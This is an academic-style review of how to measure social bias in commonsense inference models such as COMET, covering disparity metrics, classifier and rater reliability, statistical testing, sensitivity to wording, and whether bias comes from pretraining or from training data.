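where m is the number of groups and Ō is the average of their scores. The average negative score for the two pronouns is 30%, so the disparity is [(20 − 30)² + (40 − 30)²] / 2 = 100. The disparity in positive scores is zero. With only two groups, D is always the square of half the gap, so it adds nothing to the gap itself and conceals which group did worse.

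The variance is more useful with three or more groups. These counts are also invented.

| Nationality | Inferences | Negative | Positive | O⁻ | O⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 20 | 2 | 6 | 10% | 30% |
| Japanese | 20 | 3 | 8 | 15% | 40% |
| Cuban | 20 | 7 | 4 | 35% | 20% |

The average negative score is 20%, and the disparity is (10² + 5² + 15²) / 3, or about 117. For the positive scores, the disparity is (0² + 10² + 10²) / 3, or about 67. These figures are in squared percentage points. Their square roots give a typical distance from the average of about 11 points for the negative scores and 8 for the positive ones. The average and the disparity belong together because if all three nationalities had a negative score of 35%, the disparity would be zero, even though the model would be portraying everyone badly.

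Part of any disparity is due to chance. If the true rate were 20% for all three nationalities, chance alone would still produce an average disparity of about 53 with 20 independent inferences per nationality, nearly half of the 117. The disparity due to chance rises as the number of inferences falls, so disparities from tests of different sizes aren't comparable.

The most familiar stereotype in the first table, picking up the children, doesn't affect any of these scores because its label is neutral. One remedy is to use the same formula with a different label. With the label "about family", the score is 20% for "she" and 0% for "he".

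Another remedy is to skip the generation step and measure the probability that the model assigns to a fixed answer. COMET can do this for any inference, including one the tester has written, so the tester can compare the probability of "to pick up the children" after "she" and after "he". Sharma and colleagues used a similar method with language inference models, measuring how strongly a sentence about, for example, a nurse implied that the text concerned a "female occupation" or a "male occupation". One model made the same prediction for both versions in 86% of cases, but its probabilities still differed by 16 percentage points on average.

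Using probabilities also avoids some of the exaggeration that comes from forcing the model to choose. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) found that a model's pronoun choices tended to show more bias than the underlying probabilities.

### Hiding the group word from the classifier

A sentiment or regard classifier may itself react to the group word. In a study by Barriere and Cifuentes that changed only the names in tweets, Moroccan names led to a 60% increase in the number of tweets that an emotion classifier labelled angry, compared with about 3% for British names. British names led to a 23.5% increase in the number labelled as hate speech, compared with 2% for Moroccan names. A tester who gave full sentences to such a classifier could blame COMET for the classifier's own bias.

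Mehrabi and colleagues therefore mask the demographic words before scoring. Human raters may need the same precaution. Sheng and colleagues replace the group with "XYZ" for their annotators, and *BOLD* (2021), a collection of prompts for measuring bias in generated text, hides the person's name from its raters.

For a pronoun test, the masking has to cover the inference too, since "her children" would reveal the pronoun. Some clues will remain, such as "to fly back to Havana". Masking also makes stereotypes harder to detect, because a stereotype pairs a group with a trait and the classifier now receives only the trait. Masking can't remove every bias, either. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) points out that both the regard classifier and human raters may have biases of their own.

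### How well the scores match human judgement

Mehrabi and colleagues collected about 3,000 human labels for statements from ConceptNet and more than 1,500 for statements from GenericsKB, a collection of general statements from websites. They scored sentiment with VADER, a program that combines a word list with a few rules, and scored regard with the classifier that Sheng and colleagues trained. The table's last column is calculated from the two before it.

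| Source and measure | Agreement with people | Share of prejudiced statements found | Share of flagged statements that were prejudiced | Flagged for every 100 prejudiced statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet, sentiment | 83.1% | 26.4% | 53.1% | 50 |
| ConceptNet, regard | 75.4% | 69.8% | 34.2% | 204 |
| GenericsKB, sentiment | 70.3% | 43.2% | 54.1% | 80 |
| GenericsKB, regard | 60.9% | 80.9% | 33.3% | 243 |

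Sentiment has the better overall agreement with human judgments, but on ConceptNet it misses nearly three quarters of the statements that people considered prejudiced. Its agreement is still 83.1% because every neutral statement it doesn't flag counts as a match. Regard finds most of the prejudiced statements, but about two thirds of those it flags are false alarms. The negative score for ConceptNet would thus be about half the human figure with sentiment and about twice that figure with regard.

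Classifier errors may distort the comparison between groups less than they distort each group's score. If the errors affect all groups equally, they mostly make a real difference harder to see. But if a classifier always treats illness as negative regard, for example, a group whose inferences often mention illness will look worse than it should.

On COMET's output, the order is reversed, with the regard classifier matching human labels in 71.6% of cases and the sentiment classifier in only 59.2%. A classifier's accuracy on a knowledge base is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a model's inferences, and the tester should check it against human labels for a sample of the model's output.

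The regard classifier was built from little data, which helps explain its weaknesses. Sheng and colleagues had 302 labelled sentences. They used 212 for training and only 30 for the final test, where the classifier's accuracy was about 78–79%. The sentences completed openings such as "XYZ worked as", so they don't look much like COMET's fragments. *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (2020) reports a larger check with 7,200 human annotations, in which the human and automatic scores showed similar patterns. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) still uses the classifier to score text from language models.

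The choice of sentiment program can also decide the result. Akyürek and colleagues scored the same kind of GPT-2 text with two programs. The female-to-male ratio was 1.03 with VADER, slightly favouring women, and 0.94 with a neural-network classifier, favouring men. Researchers also use different cut-offs for VADER, which scores text from −1 to 1. Mehrabi and colleagues count scores at or below −0.05 as negative, while Dhamala and colleagues use −0.25.

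Human raters can judge things that these programs can't, but they often disagree. Sotnikova and colleagues asked raters whether each inference was plausible, whether it seemed to come from the person's identity or from the situation, and whether it contained a stereotype they knew. From "A Cuban person needs help", a model inferred "Then PersonX gets a job". One rater saw a negative stereotype about Cubans having problems with jobs, and another saw none. Any two raters gave the same answer about stereotypes 61% of the time, but three raters all agreed in only 22% of cases. All four raters were authors of the paper, so a larger and more varied group might recognise stereotypes that they missed.

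### Checking whether the difference could be chance

The swap test produces pairs of scores, so the analysis should compare the scores within each pair. Suppose that "he" and "she" get different scores for 20 events, and that "she" does worse in 15 of them. If the pronoun made no difference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 4% of the time. If "she" did worse in 14 events instead, the figure would be about 12%, which most researchers wouldn't count as evidence of a difference.

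A randomization test applies the same idea to the full scores. For each event, the tester flips a coin to decide whether to swap the scores for "he" and "she", and then recalculates the average gap. After several thousand rounds, the share of gaps at least as large as the real one estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, use an approximate version of this test, with 25 outputs for each prompt. They also give 95% confidence intervals from bootstrap sampling, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data.

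The tester should treat each event, rather than each inference, as one unit, as with COMET-M's training data. Rewordings of the same event belong to that unit, so the tester should keep them together when shuffling or resampling.

For the three invented nationalities, a standard chi-squared test on the negative counts gives a p-value of about 0.11, even if all 60 inferences are independent, so even a difference of 35% against 10% could be luck. Comparing more groups makes such chance differences more likely. The 14 nationalities that Sotnikova and colleagues used form 91 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold, four or five of them would look different even if the model treated every nationality alike. The tester should either correct for this or decide in advance which pairs to compare.

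### When a new wording changes the result

A statistically significant result may hold for only one way of phrasing the sentence. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) took templates from published bias tests and reworded them without changing the content much. For instance, they changed "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" to "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation".

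They then repeated the tests with RoBERTa, a language model. For sentiment analysis, 13 of 40 rewordings changed the verdict on gender bias. Nine removed a significant bias in favour of men, one reversed it, and three produced such a bias where the original wording had shown none.

Small changes to a template's wording can change the result. In one test of whether a model associated positive traits more with men or women, the template "[target] is [attribute]" led it to associate 22% of the traits more strongly with men. Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6%. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports similar results for more models and more varied rewordings.

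Newer models are also sensitive to wording, though less so in some tests. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with stereotypes. Across three equivalent wordings, 10.5% of the answers changed at least once, compared with 6.3% across three identical repeats. So more than half of the apparent effect of wording would have occurred without any change in wording, and a tester needs identical repeats to measure the rest.

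Gan and colleagues also measured how much using many templates improves a test's accuracy. They compared samples of 200 answers per model with the results from a full set of 360 templates, which varied the task and the framing as well as the wording. The bias score was off by an average of 10.6 percentage points when all 200 answers came from one template, but by only 1.9 points when they came from templates chosen at random. A tester can therefore get a much more accurate score with little extra work by spreading the same number of answers over more templates.

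The wording of a prompt can also reveal that it is a test. Gao and Kreiss gave six open models prompts about people with physical attributes such as a moustache or long hair, and measured the probability of each pronoun coming next. Making the prompt look more like a test of gender bias shifted the pronoun probabilities by about 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change), typically away from "he" and towards "they". COMET may be less prone to this because it takes an event and a relation instead of instructions. When asking a general chat model for commonsense inferences, it is better to leave out any mention of gender or bias.

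Some findings persist under rewording. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) repeated part of its test with three new wordings on six models and concluded that the original phrasing didn't explain the bias it had measured. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), GPT-6 Luna still gave lower intelligence ratings to places with higher infant mortality under nearly every wording. Its refusal rate changed most, rising from 10% to 61% in one setting. When a model refuses to answer some prompts, the tester should report refusals for each group, since the remaining answers may no longer represent the same events.

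A swap test asks about one group at a time, and its result may depend on that even if it holds under every wording. Marcuzzi and colleagues compared questions such as "Should the school hire Mary?" with questions that made the model choose between Mary and James. On three of their five main benchmarks, the models' answers looked nearly neutral when the questions were about one person, but showed clear preferences when the models had to choose. A swap test that finds no difference therefore can't rule out bias in an application that ranks people.

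The test also cannot detect a harmful inference that a model makes about several groups alike. Given the sentence "PersonX has a child", one of the logical inference models that Sotnikova and colleagues tested inferred that PersonX was forbidden to have one, whether PersonX was African American, Asian American or Amish. A comparison between those three groups would show no disparity, although the inference recalls the forced sterilisation of African American women.

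## What tests of commonsense models found, and which differences count as bias

Researchers have tested three earlier versions of COMET for bias, but not COMET-M. All the tests found that the group named in the input can change the inferences. But many of the figures rest on small samples, and researchers disagree about which differences are faults.

### How often inferences followed the group

The most direct evidence on if-then inferences comes from Sotnikova and colleagues. Using their group terms and situations, they generated about 130,000 inferences from COMET and the two logical inference models, which were copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the SNLI and MNLI datasets. They merged terms for the same group, such as "African American" with and without a hyphen, which left 61 groups, and then labelled 1,281 of the inferences by hand.

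That number is exactly 61 groups times 21 situations, so there seems to be one labelled inference for each combination. The result for any single group, such as Cubans, is therefore based on at most 21 inferences from all three models together. Nearly all the percentages from the hand labels pool the three models, so they aren't results about COMET alone.

The raters set aside inferences that were ungrammatical, implausible or uninformative, then judged the influence of identity and situation separately. Given "A Buddhist person is sleeping", an inference about a happy dream comes from the situation, while "The person is poor" probably comes from the identity.

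Identity played a part in about 29% of the inferences. The share was highest for socioeconomic groups (39%) and religions (33%), followed by political groups (29%), nationalities (25%), racial groups (23%) and genders (19%). The gap between socioeconomic groups and genders is too large to be explained by chance, but chance could explain the gap between nationalities and genders. With roughly 250 and 140 usable inferences respectively, the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −2 to 14 percentage points.

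Some 23.5% of the inferences about Filipinos and 38.9% of those about formerly incarcerated people ignored the situation altogether, but none of those about Americans, the French, men or women did. The samples are tiny, so the true rates could be quite different. The figure for Filipinos matches 4 inferences out of 17, which would fit a true rate from 10% to 47%, and none out of 21 would fit a true rate of up to about 15%.

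### Stereotyped inferences and negative inferences

About 28% of the inferences contained a stereotype that the rater knew, counting answers of "maybe", and 59% were negative about the person. Sotnikova and colleagues report that both percentages were similar for all three models, so they probably hold roughly for COMET too. Stereotypes were more common for socioeconomic groups, political groups and nationalities than for race, gender and religion. (The paper's conclusion lists religion among the most stereotyped domains, which doesn't match its own results.)

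Cubans were the most stereotyped nationality. The raters also wrote down what the inferences brought to mind, and their answers for Cubans included "alcoholics", "criminals", "friendly" and "tacos". Tacos are Mexican, so some of the inferences may not have distinguished between Latin American countries. The answers included "violent" and "intellectual" for Russians, and "pro-war" and "selfless" for Americans.

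A group can get many negative inferences but few stereotyped ones. For "woman", fewer than 10% of the inferences contained a known stereotype, but 76% were negative. For "poor", 67% were stereotyped and only about a third were negative. A test of sentiment alone would show the models treating women much worse than poor people, and a count of stereotypes would show the opposite.

The 76% is also uncertain. It is consistent with 16 of 21 inferences, which would give a 95% interval of 55% to 89%, a range that includes the overall average of 59%. The paper's text gives no corresponding figure for men, so the 76% can't show that women fared worse than men.

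Only a few figures describe COMET by itself. The raters rejected 8.1% of its inferences as unusable, compared with 7.4% for the SNLI model and 21.9% for the MNLI model. An automatic sentiment program labelled 56% of COMET's inferences negative, compared with 51% for each of the other two. But the program had no neutral label, so it had to call every inference positive or negative. It labelled "African Americans participate in demonstrations" negative with only 54% confidence. It also labelled a larger share of inferences about Protestants negative (87%) than of those about fascists (85%), perhaps because "Protestant" contains "protest".

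Sotnikova and colleagues also print one COMET inference per group for the event "PersonX has a child":

| Group | COMET's inference |
|---|---|
| man | The person is seen as responsible. |
| woman | Others want to get a new baby. |
| American | The person is seen as a parent. |
| Mexican | A counselor asks the person to stop. |
| Russian | The person gets pregnant. |
| Cuban | Others want to have a good life. |
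| Hispanic | The person is seen as untrustworthy. |

(The wording is lightly edited.) The event does not easily explain the inferences about Mexican and Hispanic people. The contrast between the man and the woman is weaker evidence, because one inference is about how others see the person and the other is about what other people want. A fair comparison would use the same question for both.

### What happens without an event

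Mehrabi and colleagues instead studied commonsense statements about 329 groups, from nationalities to professions. They collected the statements from ConceptNet and GenericsKB and counted how many were polarized, meaning positive or negative about the group. They then used a version of COMET trained on ConceptNet to generate statements about the same groups. The COMET row below is calculated from the average share of neutral statements.

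| Source | Polarized by sentiment | Polarized by regard |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| GenericsKB | 36.5% | 38.6% |
| COMET trained on ConceptNet | 37.4% | 21.8% |

Much of the gap between the two knowledge bases probably comes from their format. ConceptNet links short phrases, and many of its entries resemble dictionary definitions ("American is a citizen of America"). GenericsKB contains whole sentences from websites, where people give opinions, such as that the Chinese are a "very reclusive group of people".

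Averages also hide large differences between groups. The share of statements with negative regard reached 17% for one group in ConceptNet and 100% for one in GenericsKB. The 100% may mean little, though, because some groups have thousands of statements and others have hardly any, and a group with only two statements would score 100% if both were negative.

The statements in ConceptNet and those generated by COMET aren't comparable, so they don't show that training turned a mildly biased knowledge base into a much more biased model. ConceptNet contains whatever its contributors chose to write, whereas Mehrabi and colleagues had COMET complete every relation for every group, including "Causes". For that relation, COMET generated "poverty" for "mexican" and "terrorism" for "muslim". These completions are ugly, but the relation has no sensible completion for a group of people.

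The study reveals less about if-then inferences because the input was a single word with no event, so any answer had to be a generalization about the whole group. When the input is "The Mexican doctor left the meeting early", the model can draw on the meeting, the job and the time of day. The results show that the model associates Mexicans with poverty, but not how often that association would appear in an inference about a particular Mexican. Huo and colleagues add that the group words came from ConceptNet, on which the model had been trained, so the test may be a poor measure of how it handles new events.

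This COMET was also often wrong about nationalities, whether or not its statements were insulting. Human raters who judged a sample of its statements accepted 72.7% of those about professions and 63.9% of those about gender as valid commonsense, but only 41.0% of those about nationality or origin. They found 44% of the statements about origin polarized, about the same as for gender.

Other models trained on ConceptNet behave similarly. *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof* (Kraft and Soulier, 2024) summarizes an experiment by Melotte and colleagues in which a small language model, after training on ConceptNet, portrayed Colombians, Afghans and Indians more negatively than average.

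### Men's and women's names

The third test, a student project by Huo and colleagues, used the two COMET models trained on ATOMIC 2020, one built on BART and the other on GPT-2 XL. The students took 400 events from WinoBias, a collection of sentences for testing gender bias, and wrote one version of each with a man's name and one with a woman's. With 51 relations per event, each model produced 20,400 inferences per gender. The students also ran the events with unisex names and with "PersonX". Because the project used names instead of pronouns, it bears only indirectly on the warning in the COMET-M paper.

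The differences in sentiment were very small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the BART model's inferences had an average positive score of 0.127 for men's names and 0.123 for women's. The GPT-2 XL model had the largest gap, with 0.152 for men's names and 0.131 for women's. The project reports both gaps as statistically significant, but its test treats all 20,400 inferences as independent. Each set of 51 shares one event and one name, so the effective sample size is closer to 400, and the smaller differences might not be significant under a stricter test.

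The word counts are mixed. Consistent with the stereotype, words about family were more common for women in the BART model, and words about the home were more common for women in the GPT-2 XL model. But angry words were more common for men in BART and for women in GPT-2 XL. The students compared many categories of words and report no correction for multiple comparisons, so a few of these differences could be due to chance.

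In both models, the inferences for "PersonX" were more similar to those for men's names than to those for women's names. This suggests that the supposedly neutral placeholder may work a little like a man's name. The project reports only test statistics for this comparison, not the similarity scores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Should every group get the same inference?

All these tests need a standard for deciding when a difference counts as bias. The simplest is that a model's inferences should not depend on a person's group. Huo and colleagues adopt this standard, writing that commonsense inferences "should remain consistent regardless of a person's identity or gender". It is also the usual standard in the field. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 collections of tests for bias in language models and classified 32 as rewarding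 models that treat all groups alike.

The swap test is appealing partly because a tester can run it without knowing anything about the group's history or deciding which differences are harmful. Its standard is also plainly right for many events, such as holding a cup, where nothing that follows depends on whether the person is Cuban.

Sotnikova and colleagues reply that identical outputs aren't enough, for two reasons. Reading an offensive stereotype about their own group harms a person even if the model generates the same sentence about every other group. The same sentence can also harm some groups more than others, because more powerful groups can use it to keep the others down. Sotnikova and colleagues doubt, for example, that the inference forbidding African American women to have a child would do much harm if it were about white Americans.

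Flattering stereotypes can cause harm too. Sotnikova and colleagues point to research on the belief that women are naturally nurturing, which people have used to justify keeping women out of professional jobs. Sentiment scores can miss this kind of harm, because a model that described every woman as caring would score very well.

This argument adds a requirement to equality and doesn't imply that different outputs are acceptable. The requirement is demanding because somebody has to read the outputs and judge the harm. Wang and colleagues, who share the concern, object that labelling outputs by hand doesn't scale. Sotnikova and colleagues offer a simpler preference, that inferences should depend more on the situation than on the person's identity. If a model met that standard for everyday events, most of the differences between groups would disappear.

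### When the country is informative

Researchers who work on cultural commonsense have the opposite worry, that models assume one universal, and probably Western, set of customs. To move away from this assumption, Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson (2020), in *Toward an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning*, collected everyday knowledge about six rituals, including weddings, funerals and birthdays, from people in the United States and India. A model that infers that the bride wears white whether the wedding is in Ohio or Punjab passes a swap test because it doesn't account for Indian customs.

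*LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) applies this idea to if-then inferences. The researchers prompted GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, for inferences about a particular country, such as what people in Indonesia do at breakfast. A model trained on the results should give different answers for different countries, so a swap test that counted every difference as bias would count correct answers as biased.

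But a country may be the wrong unit for collecting commonsense. *Common to Whom?* (2026), which gathered it separately for different regions of India, criticizes earlier collections for reducing the variety within a country to national stereotypes. For example, "Indians eat rice for breakfast" is useful in some parts of the country but false in others. On this view, cultural knowledge and stereotypes can be the same kind of statement at different levels of detail.

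Wang and colleagues divide tests into three kinds, which helps sort out part of the dispute. Descriptive tests cover facts, such as which religious groups could argue for asylum. Normative tests cover what should happen, such as who should get a loan. Correlation tests measure what a model associates with a group, without specifying whether the output should match the world as it is or as it should be. Their example is completing "The woman worked as", and most tests of if-then inferences are also of this kind. When a model completes "The Cuban doctor left the country because", the test doesn't specify whether it should give the most common reason among Cuban doctors or a reason that would suit any doctor. Unless that is decided, a score can't show whether the answer is biased.

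Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 descriptive and normative questions, half of which call for a distinction between two groups and half of which don't. They score the answers with two measures:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

A, B and C count answers to questions where the model should distinguish between the groups. A counts the answers that pick the right group, B those that pick the wrong one, and C those that treat the groups alike. D and E count the answers that single out one group or the other when the model should have treated them alike.

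A tester could do the same for a commonsense model, with 100 questions about breakfast, where the country matters, and 100 about holding a cup, where it doesn't. A model that ignored nationality would pass every swap test but score 0 on DiffAware. A model that distinguished between nationalities on every question, and did so correctly for breakfast, would score 1 on DiffAware but only 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5 on CtxtAware. A good model must therefore score high on both.

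The ten models that Wang and colleagues tested in late 2024 had difficulty with this. Two that had almost perfect scores on older fairness tests seldom scored above 0.75 on either measure. Prompts that told a model to avoid bias usually lowered DiffAware further. In one case, a model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after such a prompt it said that neither gender was.

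Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can recognize such differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether a distinction between the groups was justified before answering the question. This gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. But they used only the normative questions, some of which ask whether employers should try to recruit more Black Americans for a particular job. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark those answers differently. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the questions that fit their own values.

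Another possible standard is that a model's inferences should match real frequencies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of Cuban doctors who move abroad leave mainly to escape the government and 50% leave for better pay, while the figures for Canadian doctors are 2% and 60%. A model that gives only its best guess should answer "better pay" for both nationalities. If it answers "to escape the government" for the Cuban, it is exaggerating a real difference. If it generates ten reasons for the Cuban, about three could mention the government without exaggeration, but eight would be far too many.

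This standard separates an exaggerated difference from an accurate one, which a swap test can't do. But it needs reliable figures, which seldom exist for motives. News coverage can't replace them because it favours unusual cases. Even an accurate frequency doesn't show why a particular doctor left. For open-ended cases like this, Wang and colleagues recommend designs that leave the choice to the user. Their example is a translation program that offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify gender. A commonsense model could similarly return several reasons instead of one.

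### Whose common sense it is

Even a true statement can be a poor basis for inference. *On Knowledge in AI* (Kraft, 2025) describes a knowledge base that lists only male US presidents. The list is accurate, but a model that learned from it might predict that a woman can't become president, which is false under US law. An inference about what a person will do next has the same weakness, because it assumes that someone new will follow past patterns.

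Kraft and Soulier object more broadly that AI engineers tend to treat knowledge as a "view from nowhere", equally valid for everybody, and that this hides the people who supplied it. One of their examples is Cyc, an early commonsense knowledge base. According to the philosopher Alison Adam, whose analysis they draw on, Cyc couldn't hold contradictory statements, so it could represent only one view of the world at a time. Its developers chose that view, and Adam describes the typical knower behind it as a "middle-class, Western, professional man".

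This applies to COMET-M fairly directly. When one of its annotators explains why a Cuban left Cuba, the answer is probably an outsider's guess. Once that guess is in a dataset labelled "commonsense", a user can't tell it apart from the observation that someone must have a cup before drinking from it. Both have the same format, and the model gives them equal weight.

Kraft still allows that some inferences are better than others. She draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who holds that a claim becomes more trustworthy when it survives criticism from people with different points of view and still fits the evidence. The claim about the cup would easily pass this test, and the claim about the Cuban might, but nobody has asked Cubans about it. Kraft and Soulier therefore ask for knowledge bases that document their contributors, include more people from marginalized groups and can store more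 than one answer.

### What a human label can settle

Human raters seem the obvious alternative if automatic scores can't show which inferences are stereotypes. All four raters in the study by Sotnikova and colleagues labelled the same 255 inferences, so their labels can be compared for agreement.

| Question about the inference | Three raters agreed | All four agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Is it grammatical and informative? | 91.8% | 91.0% |
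| Is it plausible? | 85.8% | 82.9% |
| Does it come from the situation? | 66.5% | 66.7% |
| Does it come from the person's identity? | 39.2% | 24.9% |
| Is it positive or negative about the person? | 37% | 26.6% |
| Does it contain a stereotype you know? | 21.8% | 0% |

The stereotype question had the lowest agreement even though it offered only three answers ("yes", "maybe" and "no"), while the questions about identity and sentiment offered five. The 61% agreement between pairs of raters on this question can't be based on the same answers as the 0% agreement among all four raters. If four raters never all agree, at most three give the same answer, so at most half of the pairs match. Perhaps the researchers used a different set of examples for the pairs, or counted "maybe" as "yes".

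Labels like these are enough to determine whether a model produces usable sentences, but not to establish that 28% is the true rate of stereotyping. Of the 1,281 inferences, 1,026 each had a label from only one person, and someone else might well have chosen a different one.

Raters also disagreed because some knew stereotypes that others didn't. Given "A Latin American person has a child", a model inferred that the person then gets pregnant. Raters who knew the stereotype that Latin American women have threateningly many children marked the inference as stereotyped, while the others saw nothing wrong. A majority vote could therefore discard the better-informed answer. One informed "yes" is worth following up when the aim is to find inferences that might hurt somebody, but a comparison of nationalities will partly measure which stereotypes the raters know.

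The raters were a Russian woman, a Chinese woman, and a white American man and woman, so at most three of the 14 nationalities in the study had a rater of that nationality. The paper acknowledges that its raters would probably miss stereotypes about Roma in Spain. It also says there are few widely known stereotypes about Native Americans or atheists, because the raters labelled only about 6% of the inferences about either group as stereotyped, but many Native Americans would probably disagree.

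Sotnikova and colleagues recommend using more raters with more varied backgrounds. For a test of what COMET-M infers about Cubans, that would mean recruiting Cuban raters, preferably some in Havana and some in Miami, since the two groups may disagree about why a doctor would leave.

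## Telling bias from pretraining apart from bias in the commonsense data

A swap test can show that a commonsense model treats Cubans and Canadians differently, but not where it learned to do so. The remedy depends on the source. If the stereotype came from the people who wrote the training inferences, collecting better inferences should help. But if the language model had already learned it during pretraining, even a flawless knowledge base might not remove it.

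### How a pretrained model can pass on a bias

Bias from pretraining reaches a commonsense model most directly through its weights, the numbers that pretraining sets and fine-tuning then adjusts. COMET-M's weights derive from BART's, so any associations BART had with "she" or "Cuban" were present before training on commonsense data began.

Developers can also carry over bias from an earlier commonsense model if they use it as their starting point. *COMET-M* started from the BART version of COMET to keep its everyday knowledge, but this would also keep its stereotypes. That version was trained on ATOMIC 2020, which has about 60 times as many entries as COMET-M's training data, so the later training had relatively little data to correct what the model had already learned.

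Finally, a language model can write the training inferences. People wrote the inferences used to train COMET-M, but a variant called COMET-M-Mimic was trained on inferences from ChatGPT. A stereotype in ChatGPT's answers could reach that variant even if neither BART nor COMET had it.

### Why PersonX may not block a pretrained bias

A model trained on ATOMIC's placeholders may still treat men and women differently. Fine-tuning on "PersonX leaves the party" mostly teaches the model the form of an inference and what people tend to do after parties. If no training example mentions "she" or "a Mexican man", nothing in the fine-tuning corrects the model for treating them differently. When a user enters one of these terms, the model has to rely on what it learned about the words in pretraining.

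The argument is easier to examine in terms of probabilities. For an event e and an inference i, a swap test of pronouns measures something like

d = log P(i | she, e) − log P(i | he, e)

which is zero if the pronoun makes no difference. Training on placeholders adjusts P(i | PersonX, e), and d doesn't appear in that quantity at all. It may still change, because every input passes through the same weights. One possibility is that the gap shrinks. The subject of an ATOMIC event is always PersonX, so a model loses nothing by ignoring the subject and looking only at the verb, and a model that did this would treat "she" and "he" alike. The argument therefore shows that a pretrained bias can survive, not that it must.

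The student project by Huo and colleagues offers some evidence of bias from pretraining, since both of its models still treated men's and women's names slightly differently after training on placeholders. The differences also depended on the language model. The students list four revealing categories of words for the BART model and ten for the GPT-2 XL model, but only anger is on both lists, and its gender difference runs in opposite directions in the two models. If ATOMIC 2020 were the main source of bias, the lists should have more in common, but chance could also explain why they hardly overlap.

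The sentiment scores are more consistent. Changing the language model from BART to GPT-2 XL raised the average negative score from about 0.06 to 0.10, whereas changing the gender of the name moved it by at most 0.006. The choice of language model clearly affects the tone of the inferences, but its effect on the gap between men and women is less certain. The project didn't test BART or GPT-2 XL before fine-tuning, so it couldn't show whether the placeholders had reduced a gap that was already there.

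A closer test of the argument comes from outside commonsense modelling. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to recognise toxic comments, using just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Such classifiers often flag harmless comments as toxic when they mention a minority. The researchers removed every comment that mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim", and trained the classifier again. Like a model trained on PersonX, the new classifier had no fine-tuning examples that mentioned the groups used to test it.

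The false alarms still followed almost the same pattern. Across the identity terms, the new classifier's bias correlated with the original's at 0.93. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a model that had no pretraining, the correlation fell to 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. The pretrained classifier even labelled a text containing only the word "gay" as toxic. Steed and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had learned this from how people use the word online.

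This is about the most direct evidence available, but a high correlation only means that the same groups had the worst results. False alarms still fell by about 7% for every 10% of mentions removed. A classifier that chooses between two labels is also very different from a model that writes inferences.

A second experiment in the same paper shows that a placeholder may not fully remove gender from the fine-tuning data either. The model predicted people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with all the pronouns removed. It was still about 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly if the surgeon was a man, and the gender gaps were similar with and without pretraining. The biographies contained other clues to gender, such as the word "mother". ATOMIC has such clues too, since an event about pregnancy suggests that PersonX is a woman. So a gap between COMET's results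 for men's and women's names isn't necessarily evidence of bias from pretraining.

### Crossing language models with knowledge bases

The best way to separate the two sources of bias is to train several commonsense models, first changing only the language model and then only the knowledge base. In the following invented example, the score is the percentage-point gap between Cubans and Canadians in the share of negative inferences.

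| | Knowledge base 1 | Knowledge base 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model A | 4 | 10 |
| Language model B | 8 | 14 |

Changing the language model from A to B adds 4 points with either knowledge base, and changing the knowledge base adds 6 points with either model. Both therefore contribute to the bias, and the knowledge base contributes slightly more. If the bottom right score were 22, however, changing the knowledge base would add 6 points with model A and 14 with model B, so there would be no single answer to how much of the bias came from the data. This could easily happen, for example if a few hints in the knowledge base brought out associations that only model B had.

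The researcher should train each combination several times, because two training runs with the same setup can produce slightly different models. The knowledge bases should also be about the same size, and the test should use only questions that both of them cover. ConceptNet and ATOMIC are hard to match this way because ConceptNet mostly describes things and ATOMIC describes events. It would also help to add a row for a model without pretraining. Bosselut and colleagues trained such a version of COMET, but they measured the quality of its inferences, not bias.

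Melotte, Ilievski and colleagues (2022), in *Where Does Bias in Common Sense Knowledge Models Come From?*, applied this design to COMET. They trained it using various combinations of three language models of different sizes and architectures and two knowledge bases built on different principles. They scored the results for sentiment and regard, and compared them on overgeneralization, disparity, unusual keywords and types of relation.

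The larger models tended to have more nuanced biases, but they were more biased than the smaller ones in certain categories, such as the "utility" of religions. Melotte and colleagues attribute this to the greater knowledge that larger models gain in pretraining. These differences between models are the most relevant evidence that the language model itself makes a difference in COMET. The explanation is plausible, but the three models differ in architecture as well as size, so architecture may also have played a part.

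Another option is to compare models that use a language model with models that don't. Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction*, did this for models that fill in missing facts in a knowledge graph, a network of facts about people and things. They took three million facts about people from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, and had four models predict people's occupations. Three learned only from the network of facts, and the fourth also used a pretrained language model. The fourth showed more gender bias on all three measures they chose.

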